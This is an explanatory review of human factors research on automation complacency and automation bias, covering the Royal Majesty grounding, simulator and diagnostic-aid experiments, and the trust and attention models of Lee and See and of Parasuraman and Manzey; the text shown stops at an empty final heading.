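# Integrated models of automation complacency and automation bias

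## What complacency and automation bias are, and how they have been explained

Automation complacency and automation bias are two problems that arise when people work with automation that is usually right. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Automation bias means using an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have described both problems in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* applies the term "automation bias" to people who rely too heavily on AI systems. Integrated models explain complacency and bias together by combining several mechanisms, mainly trust in the machine and how people allocate their attention.

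### A grounding and an engine fire

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about midday on June 9, 1995. Soon afterwards its satellite navigation receiver lost its signal because the antenna had separated from its cable. According to Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), who reconstructed the voyage from the official report, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed without any outside fix. The autopilot steered by those estimates until the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island on June 10. The ship was about 17 miles from where the officers on watch thought it was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. The bridge also had a depth alarm and a second positioning receiver, which used radio stations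 ashore. But according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the crew had left the depth alarm at 0 metres instead of resetting it to 3 on departure, so it could not sound over the shoals.

The Royal Majesty accident is a common example of complacency, although the NTSB used the term "overreliance" on the automated bridge system and also cited the shipping line's failure to train its officers. *On Your Watch*, an essay on bridge automation, argues that no single failure explains the accident. In its account, several factors were all necessary, and the gap between the ship's believed and actual positions grew for hours without anyone noticing.

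The usual example of automation bias comes from a flight simulator study in which crews faced an engine fire and had to decide which engine to shut down. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reports that 75% of pilots with an electronic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% with a paper checklist. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, concluded from the simulation that some checklists encourage crews to judge the aircraft's state from the list instead of the aircraft's own systems, which discourages them from gathering information. They said the same of crews who carried out the steps from memory, so automation was not the only cause of the problem.

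Each of those percentages probably comes from only a handful of crews. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, described what looks like the same simulation, with twelve crews from one airline and three checklists: a paper list, an electronic list on which the crew acknowledged each item, and an electronic list that marked completed items automatically.

### Two kinds of error

An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong, as the pilots who shut down the wrong engine did. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term automation bias in 1996, used it to mean a tendency to treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later used it, in *Automation Bias*, for the omission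 and commission errors that result. This change affects measurement because a person who never looks past the aid always has the tendency but commits the errors only when the aid fails.

In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, Skitka described an experiment that measured both errors. In a simulated flying task, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right.

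Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Over all 100 events, however, they gave more correct responses than the unaided students, 88.67 against 83.68.

That last result shows why complacency and bias need a normative standard, a stated rule for how much monitoring or checking would be right. A student who leans on the aid does worse on the events it gets wrong but better overall. The student is at fault if the standard is perfect use of instruments that never fail, but has gained if the standard is performance without any aid. Definitions of complacency often leave the standard out. In 1981 the aviation researcher Earl Wiener defined it as a psychological state, "a low index of suspicion", without stating how much anyone ought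 to check. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, found no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it. They also repeated the engineering psychologist Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them for problems that often lie in the design of their tools.

### Why researchers studied them apart

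Research on complacency developed around the supervision of automated processes, in which the automation does the work and a person watches for failures and steps in. Experimenters therefore measure how many failures people detect and how long they take to detect them. Research on automation bias concerns decision aids, which only advise the person making the decision, so the usual measure is how often people make the wrong decision when the advice is wrong.

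The two fields also used different theories. Researchers who studied monitoring thought in terms of vigilance and competing demands on attention. Mosier and Skitka drew on the psychology of judgement, according to which people often replace careful reasoning with heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort and usually work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, notes that researchers had typically considered the two phenomena separately.

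Omission errors fit this division badly. A student who overlooks a gauge because the aid gave no alert is in much the same position as an operator who overlooks a failure of the automation, because neither has looked at the underlying information. The Royal Majesty case also fits both descriptions, since the officers did not notice that their navigation had failed and took no action while no alarm sounded. Alberdi and colleagues make a related connection using researcher Joachim Meyer's distinction between complying with a warning and relying on the absence of one. Undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors, whether the machine is seen as a process to supervise or as an adviser.

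### Four explanations, each with one mechanism

Three of the common explanations come from Mosier and Skitka's 1996 work: people trust the machine too much, save themselves mental effort, or let responsibility pass to the machine. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) summarised this work for the US Army. Another explanation, from research on monitoring, is that competing tasks draw attention away.

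One explanation is that people shift attention from the automated task to competing tasks. Someone who must steer, talk on the radio and watch an automated system has limited attention, and gives less of it to the automated system because only the manual tasks suffer immediately when neglected. If this is right, people should miss more failures as their other work increases, and few or none when monitoring is their only task. This fits a 1993 monitoring experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which over-reliance appeared only among people who also had two manual tasks. The explanation does not require people to trust the automation. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued that operators may depend on an aid they know is unreliable, to keep mental capacity for other work.

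Skitka's experiment gives this explanation limited support. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked better than the unaided group, but the two groups' tracking did not differ reliably. This one null result does not rule out the explanation, particularly because tracking demanded the most constant attention in both groups.

One explanation is excessive trust. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mosier and Skitka's authority hypothesis holds that people follow a machine because they believe it is more reliable. If so, reliance (leaving a task or decision to the automation) should rise and fall with perceived reliability, and people who distrust the machine should check it even when busy. Dzindolet and colleagues add that the perceived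 reliability of an aid means little until people compare it with their own. People may start with a high opinion of the machine. Before 200 trials of a detection task, students expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors and a human helper about 46.

Skitka's evidence only partly supports the explanation that people trust automation too much. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of omission (a correlation of −.35) and of commission (−.44), as that explanation predicts. (Her text at one point states the reverse, but the coefficients are for estimated faults and are negative.) But it is hard to say the students trusted the aid too much, because on average they put the accuracy of its directives at about 82% when it was 94%. They still followed it against instruments they knew to be perfect. Alberdi and colleagues had a similar difficulty explaining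 the effects of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. It increased some readers' errors on some cases, and this could happen even among readers who said they mistrusted it.

**Saving mental effort.** People may rely on an aid's answer to avoid the effort of gathering and weighing information themselves. Unlike the attention explanation, this one does not require a competing task, so even a person with time to spare would be expected to rely on the aid, provided its advice arrives before they have made up their own mind.

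Dzindolet and colleagues tested for this by showing students about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and asking whether a camouflaged soldier was present. When students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, they erred on 27% of the slides the aid got wrong and 13% of those it got right. They were more likely to err by following the aid than by ignoring it, whether it was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. In other experiments, students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. They then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or the aid's, and 81% of those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate still chose their own.

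These experiments differed in what they measured as well as in the order of presentation, since one measured a judgement on every slide and the other a single choice about payment. Even so, the second result is hard to explain as effort saving, because a person who only wanted to avoid work would have no reason to reject the better source. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that the effort explanation cannot account for disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped.

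One explanation is diffusion of responsibility. People often work less hard in a group than alone, which social psychologists call social loafing, and they may do the same when they treat a machine as a team-mate. If so, they should check its work less as they come to feel dispensable, and more when the outcome matters more to them. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore suggested that over-reliance may not exist at all in combat, citing interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned their automated systems off.

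Students in Skitka's experiment who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66). They answered after the task, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why they did it. Her next experiment compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs. Pairs might make more errors because each person loafs, or fewer because a second person is also watching. The number of errors did not differ between the two groups, which could mean that neither effect occurred or that they cancelled out.

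In the same experiment, describing the two kinds of error to participants beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, compared with ordinary training, but left omission errors unchanged. Telling participants only that they must verify the aid's directives did not reliably reduce either kind. None of the four explanations obviously predicts these results. If one mechanism produces both kinds of error, an account of it has to explain why describing them to participants reduced only commission errors.

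### What an integrated model adds

An integrated model describes several mechanisms, the order in which they act, and the factors that strengthen or weaken each one. A list of possible causes is not an integrated model, because it does not specify when each cause acts.

The framework of Dzindolet and colleagues is an early attempt at an integrated model. In it, people compare the perceived reliability of the aid with that of their own work. If the aid seems better, they trust it more and also feel dispensable, so they put in less effort. Higher trust and lower effort both increase reliance. Fatigue, boredom and the number of other tasks make effort harder, while rewards and penalties make it more worthwhile. Because trust depends on the comparison, making an aid more reliable should not increase its use until people perceive it as better than themselves. Trust measured only as the aid's perceived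 reliability would not lead to this prediction. Dzindolet and colleagues use it to explain why some experiments found that reliability affected reliance and others did not.

Alberdi and colleagues described a wider network of causes for omission errors, including some paths that involve no reliance on the machine. A more sensitive detection tool usually produces more false prompts. Examining them takes time, and a reader short of time searches the rest of the image less thoroughly, so the reader may miss a cancer even where the tool has marked it correctly. Any one of several causes in the network can produce an effect by itself, and some links can run in either direction depending on circumstances.

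The value of a combined model depends on whether a single mechanism would be enough, whether the model predicts anything that each mechanism alone does not, and whether it explains more findings only by becoming harder to test. Limited attention might account for most of the findings, with trust as a by-product of experience with the machine, or trust might come first and determine where attention goes. A model that only collects known effects could be a useful catalogue without being a better explanation. If a model can use trust to explain why some people do not check the machine, workload to explain why some trusting people do, and individual differences to explain everyone else, it is difficult to say what result would count against it.

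## Lee and See's framework of trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See tried to explain two opposite failures, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation in conditions it cannot handle, as when pilots did not take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320. Disuse is rejecting automation, as paper mill operators did with automated controllers. Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people and experiments on trust in machines, and concluded that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Most of their framework concerns the decision to hand a task to a machine, and only a few parts address monitoring, which is central to complacency.

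### Trust as an attitude

Researchers had used "trust" to mean different things. Some meant an expectation about how another person will behave. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used, meant a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Others meant the risky position a person is in after acting on that willingness. Lee and See sorted these meanings using a framework by the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour.

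Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals, which makes it the second stage in the sequence of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour. Suppose a plant operator has watched an automatic controller hold a pump at the right flow all week. She believes the controller has worked well. Her trust is the favourable attitude she forms from that belief, partly by judgement and partly by feeling. She then intends to leave the pump on automatic, and she relies on the controller when she actually does so.

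Because two more stages follow trust, the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour. An operator who trusts the controller may still run the pump by hand to keep in practice, and one who distrusts it may leave it on because she has no time to run the pump herself. Reliance on a machine is therefore weak evidence of trust. Lee and See objected to defining trust as an intention or a behaviour because researchers could then confuse its effects with those of workload or self-confidence. If trust meant reliance, the claim that trust causes reliance would also be true by definition, and no experiment could test it.

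The disagreement over the definition has continued in research on AI. In *Trust Us*, Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) argued that Lee and See's definition is compatible with that of Mayer and colleagues. Their example is a driver who says she trusts her navigation system but stays on her usual route. She trusts the system but does not rely on it under Lee and See's definition, and does not trust it under Mayer and colleagues' definition. Both sides accept that an attitude towards the machine combines with other considerations to produce a willingness to use it. Wisniewski and colleagues proposed calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the willingness, which people reach by weighing perceived trustworthiness against perceived risk.

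This settles most of the verbal dispute. A questionnaire that asks people how much they trust a system measures the attitude. A record of whether they used it measures their intention only if the experimenter has controlled for obstacles such as workload. But Wisniewski and colleagues use "perceived risk" for every attitude that is not about the machine, including workload and self-confidence. This makes complacency harder to explain, because testing whether competing tasks cause it requires a separate measure of workload.

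### What people base trust on

Lee and See divided the information that trust is based on into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Mayer and colleagues had said that trust between people rests on ability, integrity and benevolence, and Lee and See matched performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence. The last match is the weakest, because a machine has no goodwill towards its user. Lee and See argued that a machine carries its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to machines that talk.

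People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator who has seen a controller work for months may conclude that its algorithm is sound, and someone who knows what a device is for may expect it to do that job well. Lee and See argued that trust with several bases is more robust than trust with one. This could explain why trust in automation seems robust in some studies and fragile in others, although much of their evidence comes from relationships between people.

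Research on couples had suggested that trust begins with predictability, moves on to dependability and ends in faith. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, ran two experiments with a simulated process plant and found that faith came first. Lee and See argued that trust has no fixed order of development and depends on the information people have. For example, someone who has read a description of a machine but never seen it run can base their trust only on its purpose. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, ran a replication with undergraduates and a simulated pasteuriser and found that dependability predicted overall trust better than faith did. That result contradicts Muir and Moray's order and is consistent with Lee and See's account only because their account allows any order. To test their account, an experimenter would have to vary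 what people know about the machine and predict the order from that.

People turn this information into trust in three ways. The analytic process is deliberate reasoning, such as estimating from past performance how likely a machine is to fail. The analogical process relies on categories, rules and reputation. In one experiment that Lee and See cited, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted the effect. The affective process is an emotional response to the machine meeting or violating expectations. Lee and See considered this the core of trust and thought that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse.

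Lee and See's evidence that feelings matter comes largely from research outside automation. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can reason normally but choose badly in a gambling task. Healthy players show a bodily reaction to risky choices, and begin to avoid them, before they can say which choices are risky. These findings make it plausible that operators' feelings affect their reliance on machines, but do not show how large the effect is.

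### How well trust matches the automation

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and Lee and See use "distrust" to mean trust that falls short of it. They added two further properties because trust can be right on average but wrong in particular cases.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system's reliability varies between 60% and 99% and an operator's trust hardly changes, her trust has poor resolution even if it is right on average. Specificity is how closely trust is matched to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts one mode of an autopilot and not another. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows short-term changes in capability, as when a driver trusts automatic steering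 less once snow covers the lane markings.

Experiments have found some functional specificity in operators' trust. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. Muir and Moray found that distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to other components. Operators in these experiments seem to have judged the parts of the plant separately, although the parts were clearly distinct and each had its own record of performance.

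A person's general tendency to trust is different from how well their trust matches a machine's actual capability. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive with automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures and people with low scores detected 18.7%, the reverse of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See speculated that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a machine's capability, and said this needed further research.

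Even perfect calibration would not guarantee good decisions. Wisniewski and colleagues point out that someone who judges a navigation system accurately can still be wrong to follow it if she underestimates her own ability to find the way. Lee and See's framework allows for this because it includes self-confidence among the factors that act alongside trust.

### What else affects reliance

In the framework, people form an intention to rely on automation from their trust together with several other considerations:

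- **Workload.** An operator with too much to do may hand over a task to a machine she does not fully trust.
- **Self-confidence.** People are less inclined to use automation when they think they can do the task well themselves.
- **Perceived risk.** The possible consequences of a failure can affect the decision as well as its likelihood.
- **Effort to engage.** Setting up the automation may take more work than it saves.

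People may also switch automation on or off simply to learn how it behaves, even at some cost to performance.

Of these, self-confidence has the most evidence. Lee and Moray found that operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to use manual control, while those with low self-confidence were more inclined to use the automatic controller. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. People can also misjudge their own ability. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation whose performance was based on their own behaviour and equally good.

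Operators may still fail to act on their intentions. They may not have enough time to switch the automation on, or may configure it wrongly. An operator who intends to use an autopilot but selects the wrong mode may appear to distrust it, or may rely on a mode she never meant to use. Training her to trust the autopilot more, or less, would not fix either problem.

### How trust and use affect each other

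Lee and See described trust and reliance as a closed loop. Trust leads people to use the automation, using it lets them observe how it performs, and what they observe changes their trust. A simple formula shows how the last step could work. Let trust, T, run from 0 to 1, and let performance be 1 when the automation succeeds and 0 when it fails:

T(next) = T + 0.2 × (performance − T)

Each experience moves trust one fifth of the way towards 1 if it is a success, or towards 0 if it is a failure. From a trust of 0.90, one failure reduces it to 0.72. Three successes then raise it to 0.776, 0.821 and 0.857, and it takes five to get back above 0.90. The failure has a larger effect than any one of these successes because trust started much closer to 1 than to 0. At a trust of 0.5, a success and a failure would have equally large effects.

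The rate of 0.2 is only an illustration. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, added a random term to the same form of update and set the rate at 0.5 because an earlier study had found that this value fitted operators' trust well. At that rate, the same failure would halve trust to 0.45, but three successes would then raise it to 0.93.

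Some findings do not fit this simple formula. According to Lee and See, trust depends especially on a machine's worst behaviour, and a small unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large constant one, but the formula treats all failures alike. They also report that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and falls than when it starts low and rises. Under the formula, early experience loses a fifth of its influence with every new observation, so it should soon stop mattering. Its influence could last longer if people who distrust a machine stop using it, because they then have fewer chances to see that it has improved.

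The same feedback can lead people with slightly different initial trust to opposite extremes of reliance. Suppose two operators each have a self-confidence of 0.70 and use the automation only when their trust in it is higher than their self-confidence. The automation never fails. The first operator starts with a trust of 0.72, so she uses the automation on every trial and sees it succeed, and after ten trials her trust is 0.97. The second starts at 0.68, so she always works by hand and learns nothing about the automation, and her trust doesn't change. Lee and See used this kind of feedback to explain why some operators adopt fully automatic control and others fully manual control.

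The effect depends on whether people can watch the automation without using it. If the second operator could see the automation succeed once while she worked by hand, her trust would rise to 0.744 and she would switch to the automation. Lee and See noted that people can often observe automation that gathers information, such as a system that marks possible targets, even when they ignore it, but they cannot observe an automatic pump controller while they run the pump themselves. In Gao and Lee's simulation, reliance recovered more slowly when people could judge the automation only by using it. They suggested this could explain why trust recovered after faults in some experiments and not in others.

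Reluctance to switch, as well as feedback, could produce some all-or-nothing use. Gao and Lee's model also includes a threshold, so a person switches between manual and automatic control only when the difference between trust and self-confidence is large enough. Without the threshold, the simulated operators switched far more often than real ones did.

### Lee and Moray's experiments

The main evidence for this account comes from experiments that Lee and Moray published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch from automatic to manual control. They rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

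The 1992 experiment introduced faults and tracked operators' trust over repeated trials. After a temporary fault, trust fell and then recovered. When the fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Both the fall and the recovery took several trials. Trust therefore has inertia, meaning it depends on its recent past as well as on what the machine is doing now.

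In their 1994 work, Lee and Moray used trust and self-confidence to predict how much operators used the automation. Lee and See report that the resulting time-series model, which describes how measurements change from one trial to the next, accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in reliance. They give this figure right after describing how trust changes over time, so a reader could think that trust alone explains that much of the variance.

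Lee's (1992) doctoral dissertation on these experiments, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The model combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's general bias towards automatic or manual control. Gao and Lee note that the 1994 model also included previous use of the automation. If people tend to leave a controller as it is, their previous choice will predict their next one well, whatever their level of trust. The figures therefore show that a model including trust described reliance well, but they do not show how much of the variance was due to trust.

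A model with several terms can also fit one set of data well by chance. That is less likely here, because the model also described operators' use of automation under different fault conditions in another of the dissertation's experiments. In that experiment, the individual biases were related to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so the biases were probably more than statistical corrections.

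Muir and Moray likewise found a high positive correlation between trust and use, and their operators preferred to do the work by hand when they distrusted the automation. Trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Otherwise, apart from a few notable exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. This is hard to reconcile with an account in which experience continually updates trust, unless the operators mostly saw what they already expected.

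All of these results concern whether people used the automation. People who use a controller may watch it closely or never look at it, and complacency is about that difference. A model could therefore predict use perfectly and still fail to predict complacency.

### Comparison with Dzindolet and colleagues

The framework of Dzindolet and colleagues combines cognitive, social and motivational processes. Lee and See thought it complemented their own and was especially useful for explaining motivation.

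Lee and See treat self-confidence as a separate attitude that later combines with trust, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues make trust itself depend on how people rate themselves against the aid. Lee and See cite an analysis from Lee and Moray's 1994 study in which trust in a controller was independent of self-confidence. This supports separating the two, at least for people running the plant in that study.

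The frameworks also treat effort differently. Lee and See's "effort to engage" is the work of setting up the automation, which discourages people from using it. In Dzindolet and colleagues' framework, effort is mainly the work of doing the task oneself, and people are encouraged to use automation to avoid it. A person may face both kinds of effort, for example when a long setup would save an hour of manual work.

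Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, made a related distinction between appraisal errors, in which people misjudge their options, and action errors, in which they knowingly choose the option with the worse expected result. Miscalibrated trust leads naturally to appraisal errors, but trust alone does not explain action errors. Most students in the coupon experiment may have made action errors when they chose their own answers after learning that the aid was far more accurate. Lee and See could attribute such a choice to another attitude in their framework, but they would need to measure that attitude to show that it was responsible.

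### Where attention enters

Lee and See's framework links trust and attention most clearly in its closed loop. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more, and Lee's dissertation likewise reports more frequent monitoring of untrusted automation. Lee and See reasoned that if people look less at automation they trust, they may miss its occasional faults, and their trust may keep growing.

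Under the formula above, an operator whose trust is 0.90 lowers it to 0.72 if she notices a failure. If she misses the same failure and assumes that the automation succeeded, her trust rises to 0.92. Over time, an operator who monitors less will therefore trust the automation more, which gives her a reason to monitor even less. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model also includes feedback loops, although attention plays a larger part in it.

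Lee and See offered this cycle as one possible explanation for poor monitoring among people with several tasks. They also mentioned Moray's alternative, that such people may be monitoring about as much as they should, given the time and effort of looking and the probability of a failure. A missed failure does not show which explanation is right, because even someone monitoring optimally would miss some. Deciding between them requires a standard for how often people should look, which Lee and See did not provide.

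Lee and See also left the effect of other tasks unclear. They wrote that highly reliable automation combined with several tasks can lead to overtrust and missed failures. But if the attention explanation is right, other tasks reduce monitoring directly. In their diagram, workload affects the intention to rely on the automation, but the attention a person has left to monitor it isn't shown separately. An operator who still uses and trusts a controller as much as before, but looks at it half as often because the telephone is ringing, would be hard to represent.

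Elsewhere in the review, Lee and See suggest that emotions help people direct limited attention when they cannot work everything out. They also cite a study in which pilots who knew that an aid for predicting aircraft movements was not completely reliable divided their attention more appropriately between the aid and the raw data. This knowledge could have affected the pilots' attention by changing their trust in the aid, or they could have checked the raw data simply because they knew the aid might be wrong. Lee and See do not say how much monitoring should fall for a given rise in trust, or what happens when a person looks at the right instrument but fails to take in what it shows.

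## Parasuraman and Manzey's integrated model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap, with attention central to both. Lee and See had given that central role to trust. A pilot who stops watching the autopilot and a doctor who accepts a computer's diagnosis without looking at the scan may have made the same mistake. Both have withdrawn attention from information that could have shown them the machine was wrong.

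### The argument for treating them together

Mosier and Skitka had described automation bias as a bias in decision making, but omission errors closely resemble the monitoring failures that complacency researchers studied. Commission errors look more like decisions, because the person follows advice. But she may follow wrong advice without looking at the information that contradicts it, or she may notice that information and give it too little weight. Only the second, called discounting, is a bias in weighing evidence. As Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey argued in *Misuse of automation*, following advice without verifying it involves a withdrawal of attention much like complacency.

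The argument therefore depends on how many commission errors come from people not looking at the information needed to check the automation. Manzey's group had people supervise a simulated spacecraft life support system with an automated diagnostic aid, and logged which readings they opened before accepting its diagnoses. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that 80% of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings needed to check it. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, this was true of six people out of eleven.

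The other five had opened everything they needed, but when the experimenters questioned them immediately afterwards, four seemed to have had little or no awareness of what they had looked at. Manzey's group treated this as another failure of attention rather than as discounting. If they were right, attention accounts for ten of the eleven errors rather than six. Eleven people are too few to estimate the proportion reliably.

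Parasuraman and Manzey also found that both problems occur in experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. These similarities are weaker evidence for a common cause, because many unrelated errors affect experts and persist after training. Instructions can also reduce automation bias without preventing it. In Skitka's second experiment, describing the errors to people beforehand reduced commission errors by about a third.

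### From complacency potential to error

The model is a diagram that starts with properties of the automation and of the person using it. The system properties include how reliable the automation is, whether its reliability stays constant, and how much of the work it does. The personal properties are lasting characteristics such as attitudes towards technology. Together, these influence the person's complacency potential, a tendency to be less attentive with a given automated system.

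The 1993 questionnaire by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured complacency potential as a characteristic of the person. In the 2010 model, complacency potential also depends on the system. A nurse might have a high complacency potential with an infusion pump that has never malfunctioned for her and a low one with a scheduling program that crashes every week. A questionnaire about automation in general would not detect this difference.

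Whether an operator's complacency potential affects her attention depends on the task context, such as competing tasks and workload, and on her own state, such as fatigue. An operator with only one screen to watch may check everything, even if she would soon stop checking once she had another task.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that when monitoring was people's only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and differences in the automation's reliability did not affect their performance. This fits the model. Reliability may have changed their complacency potential, but the change did not show without competing tasks. Another possibility is that monitoring alone was so easy that almost everyone did well, which would have hidden any effect of reliability.

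The next box is attentional bias, a shift of attention away from the information needed to check the automation. It can be selective, when a person leaves relevant readings unexamined, or inattentive, when she looks at them without taking them in. Either way, she may lose situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. For example, an operator who misses a falling tank level does not know that the tank is leaking and cannot foresee the drop in pressure.

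If the automation is working properly, her loss of situation awareness has no immediate consequence. If it fails to raise an alert, she makes an omission error, and if it gives wrong advice, she makes a commission error.

### The two feedback loops

The outcome of this sequence affects complacency potential the next time. In one feedback loop, called "learned carelessness", an operator skips part of a check and the automation turns out to be right. She has saved effort with no apparent harm, so she becomes more likely to skip the check again. In Reichenbach and colleagues' more detailed account, correct advice increases trust, trust leads people to put less effort into checking, and the lack of any penalty reinforces the reduced effort. Skipped checks cause harm less often when the aid is more reliable.

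Trust in an aid can grow without the reward for saving effort. An operator who checks everything can see that the aid is right and come to trust it more, but she never learns that skipping a check would have been harmless. Making people complete every check might therefore prevent learned carelessness if the reward matters more than trust, but it would not if trust is the main cause.

The other loop corrects the tendency, but only when the operator discovers that the automation has failed. Her trust and complacency potential then fall, and she checks more. Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures affected trust more strongly than successes did, so one failure could undo the effect of many uneventful days. If she accepts a wrong diagnosis and the fault happens to clear up, she will count the event as another success, and her complacency potential will rise.

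Correction may also be limited to one function of the automation. Bahner and colleagues exposed some people to missed alarms during training. Those people later monitored the system more closely when no alarm was showing, but checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than people who had only been warned about failures. This suggests that a person's complacency potential can differ between functions of the same system.

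### One operator over eleven shifts

Suppose an operator at a water treatment plant uses an aid that diagnoses one fault each shift. She needs five readings to verify a diagnosis. The aid is right on the first ten shifts and wrong on the eleventh.

| Shift | What happens | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | The operator likes new technology and learns that the aid is very reliable. | The person and system properties set her initial complacency potential. |
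| 1–4 | She opens all five readings each time and finds that the aid is right. | Her complacency potential rises, but she shows no attentional bias. |
| 5 | A colleague is ill, so she also has to answer the telephone. She opens only three readings, and nothing goes wrong. | The task context changes and attentional bias appears. The lack of consequences raises her complacency potential. |
| 6–9 | The calls continue. By shift 9 she opens only two readings. | Learned carelessness continues, and attentional bias grows. |
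| 10 | She has slept badly. She opens two readings but takes in only one. The aid is right again. | Her operator state worsens, attentional bias now includes looking without seeing, and she loses more situation awareness. There is still no consequence. |
| 11 | She is just as tired. The aid blames a pump, but a valve is stuck. She again takes in only one reading, which fits either fault, and accepts the diagnosis. | The automation fails, and her loss of situation awareness leads to a commission error. |
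| After 11 | The repair does not work, and she finds the stuck valve. On her next shift she opens all five readings. | Correction lowers her complacency potential and reduces attentional bias. |

The operator checked equally badly on shifts 10 and 11, but made an error only when the aid was wrong. The number of readings she opened on each shift is illustrative. The model predicts the direction of each change but not its speed, so it can't predict how many shifts would pass before someone opened only two readings.

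### Measuring complacency without counting errors

Parasuraman and Manzey argued that researchers should measure complacency by comparing people's attention with a normative standard rather than inferring it from errors. The operator in the example would appear faultless for ten shifts and careless on the eleventh if she were judged by her errors. Error counts can also make careful people look complacent, for example when a confusing display causes errors no matter how carefully they check.

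Bahner and colleagues had already used a measure of this kind. For each diagnosis, they identified the readings needed to verify it and calculated the proportion that each participant opened. Someone who opened three of five would score 0.6, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

This score treats complete checking as the correct amount. That was reasonable in the experiment, because the experimenters had warned participants to cross-check the aid, but it could be too strict at work. Suppose a full check takes two minutes, the aid is wrong once in every 200 diagnoses, and accepting a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour. Even if checking caught every error, it would prevent an average of only 0.3 minutes of wasted time per diagnosis. An operator who never checked would score 0 but would be using her time well. If a wrong diagnosis wasted ten hours, checking would prevent an average of three minutes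 of wasted time and would be worthwhile.

A standard based on Moray's view of optimal monitoring would require less checking of a very reliable aid, unless its failures had very serious consequences. Researchers using different standards could therefore disagree about whether the same operator was complacent.

Counting the readings people open also doesn't show whether they took in what they looked at. To find that out, researchers need other evidence, such as answers to the questions that Reichenbach and colleagues asked after the aid's final failure.

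### What the model does not cover

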